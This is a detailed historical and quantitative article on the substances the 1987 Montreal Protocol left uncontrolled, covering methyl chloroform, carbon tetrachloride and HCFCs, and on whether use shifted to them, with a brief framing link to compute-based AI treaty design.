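# Methyl chloroform, carbon tetrachloride and HCFCs: the substitutes the early Montreal Protocol did not control, and what they suggest for AI treaties

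## What did the 1987 Montreal Protocol count, and what did it leave out?

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a treaty that limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments adopted it on 16 September 1987, under the Vienna Convention of 1985, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. The first version covered eight chemicals. Five were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), long-lived compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon used in refrigerators, foams, aerosol cans and cleaning baths. The other three were halons, which contain bromine and were used mainly to put out fires.

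The limits left out other ozone-depleting chemicals, including the chlorinated solvents methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride, and the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a family of milder CFC-like compounds. A factory could therefore comply with the treaty by switching from a listed chemical to an unlisted one that also harmed the ozone layer. Governments added the missing chemicals to the treaty through the London Amendment of 1990 and the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992. The episode is relevant to AI policy because some proposed AI agreements count only the computation used to train a model, while developers have other ways to make a model more capable.

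### How chlorine and bromine destroy ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. Most of it sits in the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres above the ground, and there it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage living things. According to NOAA's *Twenty Questions* (2022), a primer from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, most ozone-depleting gases undergo little or no chemical loss in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. They build up there until moving air carries them into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. NOAA gives the cycle that matters most at tropical and middle latitudes:

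Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Net result: O + O₃ → 2 O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the ClO reacts with a free oxygen atom, releasing the chlorine to start again. NOAA's *20 Questions* (2010) estimates that a single chlorine or bromine atom destroys many thousands of ozone molecules. The destruction ends when the chlorine and bromine gases return to the troposphere and rain or snow washes them out.

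Bromine destroys ozone through cycles similar to chlorine's, but NOAA rates it as about 45 times as effective, atom for atom. This is why a kilogram of a halon can do more harm than a kilogram of any CFC.

How much of a gas reaches the stratosphere depends largely on its atmospheric lifetime, which NOAA defines as the time it takes for about 60% of the gas to disappear or turn into something else. Very little in the lower atmosphere breaks down CFCs, but methyl chloroform and the HCFCs contain hydrogen, which makes them vulnerable to hydroxyl (OH), a reactive molecule that removes many gases from the air. *Ozone Depletion and Chlorine Loading Potentials*, a chapter by Pyle, Solomon and colleagues in the 1991 international scientific assessment, puts the lifetime of CFC-113 at 110 years and that of methyl chloroform at 6.1. It also estimates that methyl chloroform would last about 47 years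 if it broke down only in the stratosphere. About 13% of the methyl chloroform in the air (6.1 divided by 47) therefore breaks down in the stratosphere, and the rest is removed before it can reach the ozone layer.

### One unit for different gases

To add different gases together, the negotiators needed an exchange rate. They used the ozone depletion potential (ODP), a measure that the atmospheric scientist Donald Wuebbles had suggested in 1983:

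ODP of a gas = ozone loss from emitting a kilogram of the gas ÷ ozone loss from emitting a kilogram of CFC-11

Both losses cover the whole time that the gas stays in the atmosphere. CFC-11 has an ODP of 1 by definition.

Most of an ODP comes from three properties of the molecule: how long it lasts, how many chlorine atoms it carries and how much it weighs. Pyle and colleagues multiply these together, each relative to CFC-11, to get the chlorine that a kilogram of gas delivers to the stratosphere. CFC-11 has a lifetime of 55 years in their figures, a molecular weight of 137.4 and three chlorine atoms. Methyl chloroform has a weight of 133.4 and also three chlorine atoms, so the sum is

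(6.1 ÷ 55) × (137.4 ÷ 133.4) × (3 ÷ 3) ≈ 0.114

Correcting for how readily the gas releases its chlorine in the stratosphere then raises the figure to an ODP of 0.12. For HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, the same multiplication gives 0.152, but the gas breaks down so slowly in the stratosphere that a much larger correction lowers its ODP to 0.055.

An ODP measures a gas's long-run effect on ozone, so it understates the near-term harm from short-lived gases. HCFCs release their chlorine within years, while CFC-11 depletes ozone over many decades. Pyle and colleagues warned that the near-term effects of HCFCs and many halons would exceed their ODPs, in some cases by a factor of two to five.

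### What Annex A listed

Annex A of the treaty lists the controlled substances. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003) reproduces it with the rest of the 1987 text.

| Group | Substance | ODP in the treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | CFC-11 | 1.0 |
| I | CFC-12 | 1.0 |
| I | CFC-113 | 0.8 |
| I | CFC-114 | 1.0 |
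| I | CFC-115 | 0.6 |
| II | Halon-1211 | 3.0 |
| II | Halon-1301 | 10.0 |
| II | Halon-2402 | 6.0 |

UNEP's *Decision I/9* shows that the original annex listed the ODP of halon-2402 as "to be determined", and that the parties set it at 6.0 at their first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989. A footnote to the annex describes all the ODPs as estimates, subject to periodic revision.

Each country multiplies its yearly tonnage of every listed substance by the ODP in the annex and adds up the results within each group. The total is the treaty's "calculated level", measured in ODP tonnes. Article 1 defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a government can get the figures from a few manufacturers and from customs, without measuring use in thousands of workshops and kitchens.

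Suppose a country makes 10,000 tonnes of CFC-12, exports 3,000 tonnes of it and imports 2,000 tonnes of CFC-113. Its calculated consumption of Group I substances is 10,000 − 3,000 + (2,000 × 0.8), or 8,600 ODP tonnes. The following year it may use more CFC-113 to clean circuit boards if it cuts as many ODP tonnes elsewhere, perhaps by taking CFC-12 out of aerosol cans. It cannot offset CFCs against halons, because each group has its own total.

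This flexibility let governments and companies make the cheapest cuts first. It also meant that the sum treated any chemical outside the annex as if its ODP were zero. The ban on imports from countries outside the treaty and the duty to report data applied only to controlled substances, so a government did not have to report even a doubling of its factories' use of methyl chloroform.

The sum also covers only bulk chemicals. The 1987 definition of a controlled substance excludes anything already inside a manufactured product, and the parties confirmed in 1989 that aerosol cans, refrigerators and fire extinguishers were such products. The CFC in an imported refrigerator is therefore counted in the country that produced or bought the gas in bulk, not in the country where the refrigerator eventually leaks.

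### The 1987 schedule

All the limits took 1986 as their base year. For countries without developing-country status they were as follows.

| From | CFCs (Group I) | Halons (Group II) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 July 1989 | 100% of the 1986 level | No limit |
| 1 January 1992 | 100% | 100% of the 1986 level |
| 1 July 1993 | 80% | 100% |
| 1 July 1998 | 50% | 100% |

These percentages applied to consumption. Production could exceed them by 10% of the 1986 level at first, and by 15% from 1998, to supply developing countries and to let countries merge production in fewer plants. A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of controlled substances per person could delay each step by ten years. The parties could also cancel the final cut to 50% by a two-thirds majority that represented two-thirds of their consumption.

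The original Protocol required countries to halve CFCs over a decade and freeze halons, but not to phase out either. *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, a summary from the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes CFCs as the only substances in the 1987 agreement. This is a slip, since the second paragraph of Article 2 freezes halons.

### The feedstock exclusion

Much of the chemical industry's output is feedstock, which other plants turn into different chemicals. The treaty does not count feedstock as production. The 1987 text subtracts only the amounts that a country destroys with approved technology. The parties added the feedstock exclusion at Helsinki in 1989, though writers often date it to 1987. Decision I/12B took out of "controlled substances produced" any amount "entirely used as a feedstock in the manufacture of other chemicals", along with recycled material. The amended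 text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) now includes the exclusion in its definition of production.

Excluding feedstock avoids counting the same chlorine twice, since carbon tetrachloride that is turned into CFC-12 no longer exists. This reasoning holds as long as little escapes along the way. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, trace the exclusion to an assumption that only 0.5% of production would leak and that feedstock use would shrink. The technical panel that produced the 0.5% estimate reported after the London meeting of 1990, so the estimate better explains why governments kept the rule than why they adopted it.

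Governments set feedstock use aside as negligible, but neither half of the assumption behind that decision has held. Reimann and colleagues estimate typical losses at 3.6% of production, and at 4.3% for carbon tetrachloride, and they report that feedstock use of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. They calculate that if losses continue at these rates, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will recover about seven years later than it would with losses of 0.5%. That estimate has a range of 6 to 11 years and depends on how fast demand grows for the plastics and refrigerants made from these feedstocks.

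Most carbon tetrachloride was used to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, so the feedstock exclusion would have kept a large part of its production out of the accounts even if negotiators had put it in Annex A. That part was also bound to fall as CFC production fell. Any estimate of how far users moved to carbon tetrachloride therefore has to separate its use as a solvent from its use as a raw material.

### The chemicals outside the list

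Four unlisted chemicals matter most for what followed. The lifetimes and ODPs here are the 1991 estimates of Pyle and colleagues.

| Chemical | Main use | Lifetime (years) | ODP | Status in 1987 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methyl chloroform (1,1,1-trichloroethane) | Degreasing metal and cleaning parts | 6.1 | 0.12 | Unlisted, in wide use |
| Carbon tetrachloride | Raw material for CFC-11 and CFC-12; some solvent use | 47 | 1.08 | Unlisted, in wide use |
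| HCFC-22 | Air conditioning and refrigeration | 15.8 | 0.055 | Unlisted, in wide use |
| HCFC-141b | Blowing foams, cleaning | 10.8 | 0.11 | Unlisted, a prospective CFC replacement |

The treaty later adopted rounded ozone-depletion potentials of 0.1 for methyl chloroform and 1.1 for carbon tetrachloride. Kilogram for kilogram, carbon tetrachloride is about as harmful as the worst of the listed CFCs, while HCFC-22 does about a twentieth of the damage of CFC-11. NOAA lists the two solvents, along with the CFCs, as historically the most important chlorine-containing gases from human activity. Negotiators still left them out, for reasons involving toxicity, markets and the state of the science in 1987.

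### A worked example

If a factory that cleans electronic parts with 1,000 tonnes of CFC-113 a year stops using it, its country's calculated consumption falls by 800 ODP tonnes, because the treaty gives CFC-113 an ODP of 0.8. The fall is the same whatever the factory does next.

If the factory cleans with water and detergent instead, the real reduction is the full 800 ODP tonnes. If it buys 1,000 tonnes of methyl chloroform, it adds back 100 ODP tonnes, and the real reduction is 700. If it buys 1,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, it adds back 1,100, so the harm to ozone rises by 300 ODP tonnes while the official figure still falls by 800.

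The example assumes that the factory needs the same weight of each solvent and that all of it eventually evaporates. It also relies on the treaty's ODPs, which scientists have revised several times. The table repeats the calculation with the 1991 estimates and with values from a 2002 NOAA table.

| ODPs from | CFC-113 | Methyl chloroform | Carbon tetrachloride | Change after a switch to methyl chloroform | Change after a switch to carbon tetrachloride |
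| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The treaty | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.1 | −700 | +300 |
| Pyle and colleagues, 1991 | 1.07 | 0.12 | 1.08 | −950 | +10 |
| NOAA, 2002 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.73 | −880 | −270 |

Switching to methyl chloroform removes nearly nine-tenths of the harm on every set of figures. The result for carbon tetrachloride depends on the figures used. Switching to it clearly increases the harm on the treaty's figures, makes almost no difference on those of 1991 and modestly reduces the harm on those of 2002, mainly because the later estimate gives carbon tetrachloride a much shorter lifetime, 26 years instead of 47. On every set of figures, at least 70% of the reduction that the country could report after switching to carbon tetrachloride would not have happened.

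Few factories would have chosen to make that second switch, because carbon tetrachloride is toxic. Methyl chloroform came onto the market in the 1950s as a substitute for it, according to the online encyclopedia Enviropedia.

### Regrettable substitution

In chemical policy, a "regrettable substitution" occurs when users replace a restricted substance with an unrestricted one that causes the same or comparable harm. The Montreal Protocol later produced a well-documented case. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) recounts how hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs and then HCFCs. HFCs contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, but they are very powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to cut back HFCs, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

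Even HFCs are a mixed case. Replacing CFCs with them ended one harm, ozone depletion, which was the treaty's purpose, but continued another, because both warm the climate. Whether a substitution is regrettable depends on which harm one counts and on what users would otherwise have done. Replacing CFC-113 with carbon tetrachloride would have met the definition, judging by the ODPs that governments used at the time. Replacing it with methyl chloroform fits the definition badly, since only about an eighth of the original harm remained. That substitution becomes regrettable mainly where the cheap solvent kept a factory from switching to water-based cleaning, or where users bought far more of it than the CFC it replaced.

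## Why were these chemicals left off the list in 1987?

Negotiators left out the two solvents and the HCFCs mainly because the talks began as an effort to limit chlorofluorocarbons, not because the other chemicals were unknown to them. Scientists had connected carbon tetrachloride with stratospheric chlorine by 1974 and methyl chloroform with ozone loss by 1978, and a NASA scientist named methyl chloroform to governments less than three months before formal talks opened in December 1986. But some experts wanted to limit only two chlorofluorocarbons, and there was a reason for leaving each of the other chemicals until later, which was strongest for HCFCs and weakest for methyl chloroform.

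### What scientists knew before 1987

Talbot concedes in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*, a 1992 law journal comment, that some evidence of the potential harm from carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform already existed when the treaty was signed. Some accounts nevertheless date the discovery that they deplete ozone to the years after the treaty, and Talbot's own comment lists that discovery among the events that forced governments to revise the agreement.

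A good deal of research on these chemicals and ozone existed before 1987. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, the chemists who first warned that CFCs could destroy ozone, also published a paper on the chlorine that carbon tetrachloride releases in the stratosphere. A 1978 paper in *Science* covered methyl chloroform's effect on ozone. In February 1979 the US Environmental Protection Agency held a two-day conference on methyl chloroform in Washington. The *Proceedings of the Conference on Methyl Chloroform and Other Halocarbon Pollutants*, which the agency published in 1980, contain most of what governments needed to know.

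A. P. Altshuller, an EPA scientist, told the conference that methyl chloroform and HCFC-22 might both contribute to ozone depletion. Rowland estimated that 15 to 20% of methyl chloroform breaks down in the stratosphere, which made it between a tenth and a fifth as harmful as CFCs, tonne for tonne. The treaty later adopted a figure of 0.1, the bottom of that range. Thomas Lapp of the Midwest Research Institute put the long-run ozone loss from methyl chloroform at 10 to 20% of the loss from CFCs.

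Hanwant Singh and colleagues at the research institute SRI International had also measured these gases around the world. Multiplying each gas's concentration by the number of chlorine atoms in its molecule gives the chlorine it carried around the start of 1978, in parts per trillion (ppt).

| Gas | Average concentration (ppt) | Chlorine carried (ppt) | Yearly rise in chlorine (ppt) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
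| CFC-12 | 238 | 475 | 38 |
| CFC-11 | 143 | 428 | 39 |
| CFC-113 | 19 | 57 | Not reported |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 121 | 482 | 8 |
| Methyl chloroform | 95 | 285 | 48 |

Carbon tetrachloride already carried as much chlorine as CFC-12. Together, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform carried more than 13 times as much as CFC-113, which the treaty listed. These figures overstate the threat from methyl chloroform, because most of it breaks down before reaching the ozone layer. The growth rates in Singh's data come from northern latitudes. They show methyl chloroform rising by 17% in a year, but another team at the conference had found a rise of only 7%.

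The main uncertainty was how long methyl chloroform lasts in the atmosphere, which directly affects how much harm it does. Estimates ran from about one year to 15. Proof that chlorine was destroying ozone over Antarctica came only after governments had signed, but they had listed CFCs without it. *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005), US Senate testimony by the chief American negotiator, says that the first results of the 1987 Antarctic expedition arrived about two weeks after the signing and that a wider scientific review followed in March 1988. The new findings made it look more urgent to control every source of chlorine, but the solvents were already known to be sources.

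### Who wanted a longer or a shorter list

In September 1986 experts from 26 countries met in Leesburg, Virginia, to compare ways of controlling CFCs. Negotiations had stalled the year before. The European Community wanted to cap the capacity of CFC factories, while a rival bloc, the Toronto Group, wanted a worldwide ban on CFCs in aerosol cans. UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986) summarises the papers the experts brought, several of which include positions on which chemicals to cover.

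| Source of the paper | Proposed coverage |
| --- | --- |
| Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a US environmental group | CFC-11, CFC-12, CFC-113, HCFC-22, halons and "certain other chlorinated compounds" |
| Environment Canada | CFCs at first, with a compulsory review every three to five years that could add other substances |
| An official of Japan's trade ministry | CFC-11 and CFC-12 |
| Atochem, a French CFC producer | CFC-11 and CFC-12 |
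| A West German legal scholar | CFC-11 and CFC-12 |

These experts' papers did not commit any government, but they show how far apart the opening ideas were. NRDC wanted an 80% cut in everything on its list within five years and a full phase-out within ten. The Japanese paper proposed only that countries hold their capacity for two chemicals at present levels and try to limit use. The Soviet expert proposed no list, but gave the highest priority to finding alternatives to CFC-11 and CFC-12 because those two chemicals dominated production.

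Michael Gibbs, a consultant whose papers the United States submitted, made the best practical case for controlling a long list of chemicals. His modelling indicated that if governments covered more chemicals, they could protect ozone equally well with gentler limits. He also warned that controls on one set of chemicals might lead to the use of substitutes that also harmed ozone.

Irving Mintzer of the World Resources Institute modelled a similar problem using chlorine loading, the total chlorine that long-lived gases carry in the atmosphere, measured in parts per billion by volume (ppbv). Without controls, past and future emissions of CFC-11 and CFC-12 would commit the atmosphere to about 14 ppbv by 2075. Limits on particular uses, such as a ban on aerosols, would still leave 12 to 14 ppbv if producers could sell the same chemicals for other purposes. Holding total production at its 1984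 level would reduce the figure to 7 ppbv. Mintzer's reasoning about permitted uses applies equally to permitted chemicals.

Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who closed the technical sessions, told the delegates that it made no difference to ozone whether chlorine came from CFC-11, CFC-12, CFC-113 or methyl chloroform. In the UNEP report's wording of his point, "Ozone only responds to the total burden of stratospheric chlorine."

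The delegates discussed whether to stop at CFC-11 and CFC-12 or to include other CFCs and other ozone depleters, and left the matter open. But the working group that took over in December was named for the task of drafting "a Protocol on the Control of Chlorofluorocarbons", so anyone who wanted to add a solvent had to argue for going beyond CFCs.

### How CFC-113 came to be included

Robert Reinstein, a US trade negotiator who joined the talks in April 1987, later recorded his memories for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST). In the extracts ADST published, he names the five CFCs and three halons that negotiators picked but does not explain the choice. Benedick does not explain it in his testimony either.

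The most likely explanation is an American rule from a decade earlier. When US agencies prepared their 1978 ban on CFCs in aerosol cans, many participants wanted it to cover only CFC-11 and CFC-12. Klauder, a speaker at the 1979 conference, said it became clear in later meetings that manufacturers could switch to CFC-113, CFC-114 and similar compounds, which might make the rule ineffective. The agencies therefore regulated all fully halogenated CFCs, meaning those that contain no hydrogen. All five CFCs in the Montreal Protocol fit that definition.

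CFC-113 had important users to defend it. Electronics firms washed semiconductor chips with CFC solvents because, as Reinstein recalls, water left traces that stopped the chips from working properly. Countries could offset more of one CFC with less of another, which probably made it easier to accept limits on CFC-113, especially for Japan, whose official had proposed limiting only CFC-11 and CFC-12.

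The same definition explains why these chemicals were left off the list. HCFCs were excluded because they contain hydrogen. Methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride contain no fluorine, so they are not chlorofluorocarbons. Carbon tetrachloride was omitted even though it does more harm to the ozone layer per kilogram than any of the five listed CFCs.

Negotiators did include halons, which are not CFCs. Reinstein remembers "a big push" to do so because halons were such potent ozone depleters, even though the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to protect their use in military aircraft. Among the experts at Leesburg, Gibbs had considered the effect of halons small, while John Hoffman of the EPA had insisted that it was important. Governments could therefore go beyond CFCs when enough of them pressed for it. Neither Reinstein's account nor Benedick's testimony shows any sign of a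 similar push to control the solvents in 1987.

### Methyl chloroform: weak by the kilogram, but sold in bulk

At the 1979 conference, Dow Chemical, which made about half of the world's methyl chloroform, argued against controlling it. Brock Neely and G. Agin of Dow compared how much chlorine different products would eventually send into the stratosphere each year. They put the figure at 500,000 tonnes for CFC-11 and CFC-12 at their 1973 rate of production, and between 21,000 and 47,000 tonnes for methyl chloroform at its 1978 rate. If sales grew by 6% a year, methyl chloroform would take roughly 38 to 55 years to match the CFCs. Because the gas lasts only a few years in the air, a later cut would work quickly. Neely and Agin concluded that methyl chloroform belonged "very low on the priority list of potential environmental hazards".

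Their comparison was reasonable for 1979, but it assumed that CFC production would stay constant. At 6% growth, sales double about every 12 years, so halving CFC production, as the 1987 schedule required, would bring the crossover forward by about 12 years. The 6% rate was also open to doubt. By Dow's own figures, emissions had risen from about 140 tonnes in 1951 to 476,000 in 1978, growing by an average of about 16% a year over the last 16 years of that period.

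Rule 66, a Los Angeles smog regulation of 1966 that other places copied, had already shown what could happen when regulators restricted a competing solvent. It restricted trichloroethylene, which contributes to smog, and exempted methyl chloroform, which hardly does. Louis Schlossberg of Detrex, a maker of degreasing machines, described the effects. US production of trichloroethylene fell from 219,000 tonnes in 1966 to 132,000 in 1977, while emissions of methyl chloroform rose from 110,000 tonnes to 271,000. Schlossberg was not a neutral witness, since Detrex sold both solvents and wanted regulators to treat them alike. But Robert Kellam of the EPA agreed that the agency could no longer encourage the switch to methyl chloroform, because it might damage the ozone layer.

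A low ODP is also a poor reason to omit a chemical from a treaty that weights every chemical by its ODP. With methyl chloroform on the list, users would still have had a strong incentive to choose it over CFC-113, and governments would have seen the total if sales soared. Monitoring it would not have been especially hard either, since one company made half the supply.

The list of participants at Leesburg includes Hugh Farber of Dow, though nothing in the report shows that Dow argued against covering its product. Dow took the gas's short lifetime to mean that governments could safely wait, but for Talbot and others who wanted controls, it meant that a phase-out would lower chlorine levels within years, while a cut in CFCs would take decades to show results.

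### Carbon tetrachloride: expected to shrink with CFCs

Most carbon tetrachloride was made into CFC-11 or CFC-12, so limits on CFCs would reduce its production too. Rowland told the 1979 conference that, according to a trade journal, US action against aerosols had already reduced carbon tetrachloride production, but the same journal forecast that production would soon rise again.

The argument does not cover carbon tetrachloride used as a solvent. Talbot reports that the EPA did not consider the chemical because it believed solvent use had declined significantly. That was largely true in the United States, where its toxicity had ended its use in cleaning. But many plants in Eastern Europe and the developing world still relied on it, and its concentration in the air was rising. It cost about $0.25 a pound, while substitutes could cost as much as $1. Cutting CFCs would not reduce this use,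 and might even lower the chemical's price by leaving manufacturers with spare capacity.

Listing carbon tetrachloride in 1987, before the parties had exempted feedstock, would have counted much of its chlorine twice. This may have discouraged negotiators, although neither Reinstein nor Benedick mentions it, and one sentence exempting feedstock would have solved the problem. Countries that had already stopped using carbon tetrachloride as a solvent would have lost little by listing it, so its omission is the hardest to defend on grounds of cost.

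### HCFCs: wanted as replacements

Leaving HCFCs off the list served to assure the companies developing them that they would have a market. Users of refrigerators and air conditioners could not simply return to the older refrigerants, since ammonia is toxic and propane and butane burn easily. According to Reinstein's account for ADST, HCFCs and HFCs were the main substitutes that DuPont and other producers were developing.

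Gibbs's modelling gave this some support, finding no significant ozone loss from substitutes with very low ODPs if they came in as governments restricted stronger chemicals. NRDC took the opposite view and put HCFC-22 on its list. There were also earlier scientific grounds for caution. In 1979 Altshuller calculated that HCFC-22 had a lifetime of more than 40 years, long enough for much of it to reach the stratosphere. Later research cut that estimate by more than half.

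Governments could have encouraged HCFCs without leaving them off the list. Even if the treaty had counted HCFC-22, a company that replaced a tonne of CFC-11 with a tonne of HCFC-22 would have cut its total by more than 94%. The better argument for leaving HCFCs off is that a company deciding whether to build an HCFC plant would have seen their listing as a warning of cuts to come, and might have kept making CFCs for longer. The 1987 text did not address the separate question of how long the exemption should last.

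### Was a short list the price of agreement?

Defenders of the 1987 treaty can point out that it nearly failed. Benedick recalls that the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed controls on CFCs, and that the Community's position rested largely on data from a few producers. American negotiators once came across an official Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a CFC producer. Scientists had not yet measured a meaningful loss of ozone outside Antarctica, so governments were accepting immediate costs to avoid a danger predicted mainly by computer models. A longer list of controlled chemicals would have given more companies a reason to oppose the treaty.

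Delay would also have been costly. A RAND Corporation paper at Leesburg compared imposing limits immediately with waiting five to ten years for better science. It found that acting immediately was cheaper if the chance that cuts would prove necessary exceeded about 30 to 50%.

Governments also planned for revision from the start. Canada's proposal included regular reviews of which chemicals to cover. Benedick, who chaired the Leesburg workshop, closed it by commending the idea of an interim protocol that could be revised early as the science developed. Article 6 of the final treaty required the parties to reassess the controls in 1990, and at least every four years after that, based on scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. The first review began early, in 1989, and by 1992 the parties had brought both solvents and the HCFCs under control. Benedick describes the Protocol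 as designed to change as uncertainty narrowed, and notes that the list grew from eight chemicals to more than 90.

This history shows that agreement was difficult and that revision worked, but not that listing the solvents would have prevented agreement. The opposition Benedick describes was to controlling CFCs. Reinstein did tell the EPA that the country needed "the treaty everybody can agree to", but that dispute was over whether to measure production or consumption, not which chemicals to list. Negotiators included CFC-113 and the halons even though industries and armed forces depended on them. Solvent makers and their customers might have resisted just as hard, or harder, but there is little evidence that anyone tested this.

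A review clause suits questions that more research can answer, such as what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, which Watson asked policymakers to set aside for a year or two while scientists investigated. It was less suited to the omission of methyl chloroform, because governments did not need more research to know that the chemical contains chlorine. Adding a chemical later also requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

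Negotiators could have required countries to report how much of the unlisted chemicals they made and used, without limiting either amount. Producers would have lost no sales, and the first reviewers would have had official figures on the substances they were considering. The parties adopted this arrangement for HCFCs in 1990.

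## Did use really move to the unlisted solvents?

Some use probably moved to methyl chloroform, but production figures do not show users abandoning CFC-113, the listed solvent, for it. Methyl chloroform production grew faster after governments signed the treaty in 1987. But CFC-113 sales kept rising until 1989, and when they fell sharply in 1990, American demand for methyl chloroform was flat or falling. There is much less evidence on carbon tetrachloride, too little to rule out a significant shift to it.

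### Two solvents growing together

In June 1990 a British trade minister gave Parliament industry figures for methyl chloroform production in Western Europe, the United States and Japan, which are in Hansard, the official record of debates. The closest comparable data for CFC-113, the listed solvent, are in *CFC-113 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002), a table from the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC). About 99% of those sales went to cleaning, aerosols and other uses that release the chemical within a year.

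The table below compares both series with a simple counterfactual in which each series keeps growing after 1987 at its average rate for 1985 to 1987. Amounts are in thousands of tonnes, and the differences come from unrounded figures.

| Year | Methyl chloroform produced | On trend | Difference | CFC-113 sold | On trend | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | 588 | | | 187 | | |
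| 1986 | 609 | | | 197 | | |
| 1987 | 627 | | | 226 | | |
| 1988 | 678 | 647 | +31 | 247 | 248 | −1 |
| 1989 | 717 | 669 | +48 | 251 | 273 | −21 |
| 1990 | | | | 175 | | |

Methyl chloroform production grew by 6.6% in the two years to 1987. The same growth over the next two years would have brought it to about 669,000 tonnes in 1989, so actual production was about 48,000 tonnes above trend. At the treaty's ODP of 0.1, the excess was about 5,000 ODP tonnes, or roughly half a percent of the CFCs that producers reported making that year.

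The trend rests on only two years of growth. Using the first year alone gives an excess of 44,000 tonnes, and using the second gives 52,000. A larger problem is that 1985 may have been a low point. American production had fallen from 315,000 tonnes in 1980 to 268,000 in 1985, according to trade estimates in EPA's *Locating and Estimating Air Emissions from Sources of Methyl Chloroform* (1994). So part of the later growth may have been an ordinary recovery.

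Sales of CFC-113 rose by 11% between 1987 and 1989, although one would expect them to fall if users were switching to methyl chloroform in large numbers. This does not rule out displacement, because sales might have grown faster if nobody had switched. Growth did slow, and by the end of 1989 sales were about 21,000 tonnes below trend. If a tonne of methyl chloroform replaced each of those tonnes, switching would explain a little under half of the excess methyl chloroform.

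The timing doesn't fit switching well, though. Methyl chloroform jumped by 8% in 1988, its fastest growth in the series, while CFC-113 stayed almost exactly on trend. The result also depends on the base period. CFC-113 sales grew by about 14% a year between 1983 and 1987, and at that rate they would have reached 295,000 tonnes in 1989. The gap would then be 43,000 tonnes, nearly as large as the methyl chloroform excess. The totals are consistent with a fair amount of switching, but other evidence is needed to show whether it happened.

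### Why CFC-113 users could stay where they were

The treaty put little pressure on CFC-113 users in these years. Its first limit, a freeze on each country's total consumption of CFCs, took effect only on 1 July 1989. Any users who switched before then must have done so in anticipation of the limits or for some other reason.

The freeze also applied to the ODP-weighted total, not to each chemical, so cuts in one could offset growth in another. AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, a compilation of manufacturers' reports, shows that production of CFC-11 fell by 21% and CFC-12 by 11% between 1987 and 1989. The manufacturers' total for the five listed CFCs was about 907,000 ODP tonnes in 1989, slightly below the 932,000 of 1986, even though production of CFC-113 had grown by 28% over those three years. By using less CFC-11 and CFC-12, makers of aerosols, foams and refrigerators had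 in effect left room under the freeze for the electronics industry to keep buying CFC-113, its preferred solvent. The treaty set national limits and these totals are worldwide, so the amount of room varied from country to country.

In 1990 CFC-113 sales fell by 30%, or about 77,000 tonnes, though the Protocol did not require it. Total CFC production that year was about a third below its 1986 level, while the limit was still 100% of that level. Companies were probably preparing for the much tighter schedule that governments agreed in London in June 1990. But the London agreement also set an end date for methyl chloroform, so anyone who then switched to it from CFC-113 would expect to have to switch again. For only about a year, the treaty restricted CFC-113 while methyl chloroform was uncontrolled and had no planned phase-out.

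### What happened in 1990

Replacing the lost CFC-113 with equal weights of methyl chloroform would have required world production of methyl chloroform to rise by more than 10% in 1990. Production did rise somewhat. *Short-Lived Ozone-Related Compounds* (Kurylo, Rodriguez and colleagues), a chapter of the 1998 international ozone assessment, gives 1990 as the peak year and puts 1995 sales at 220,000 tonnes, less than a third of the 1990 figure. Sales in 1990 must therefore have exceeded 660,000 tonnes, but this minimum is too imprecise to show how much production grew between 1989 and 1990.

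American figures are more precise. The trade estimates in the 1994 EPA report run as follows, in thousands of tonnes.

| Year | US production | US exports | US demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | 268 | 18 | 256 |
| 1986 | 296 | 39 | 262 |
| 1987 | 315 | 50 | 273 |
| 1988 | 329 | 43 | 296 |
| 1989 | 356 | 56 | 312 |
| 1990 | 365 | 56 | 293 |
| 1991 | 295 | Not given | Not given |

Production rose by only 2.5% in 1990, while demand fell by 6%. The demand figure may be too low, because production plus imports minus exports comes to 313,000 tonnes, which would mean demand was flat. Either way, a large increase in new customers is unlikely.

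American producers could have met a sudden rise in demand. Their plants had a capacity of 477,000 tonnes a year from 1986 to 1992 and were running at about two-thirds of it in 1987. The unused third, 162,000 tonnes, equalled more than 70% of the CFC-113 sold worldwide that year. It was reasonable to worry that users might switch quickly, because producers wouldn't have had to build new plants first. But by 1990 the plants were still running at only 77% of capacity.

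Production then fell by 19% in 1991, when the United States began taxing methyl chloroform at 13.7 cents a pound. American exports rose that year from 52,000 tonnes to 74,000, according to *Production, Import/Export, Use, and Disposal*, a chapter in a US health agency's profile of the chemical. Foreign buyers may have been replacing CFC-113, or American producers may have been exporting what they could no longer sell at home.

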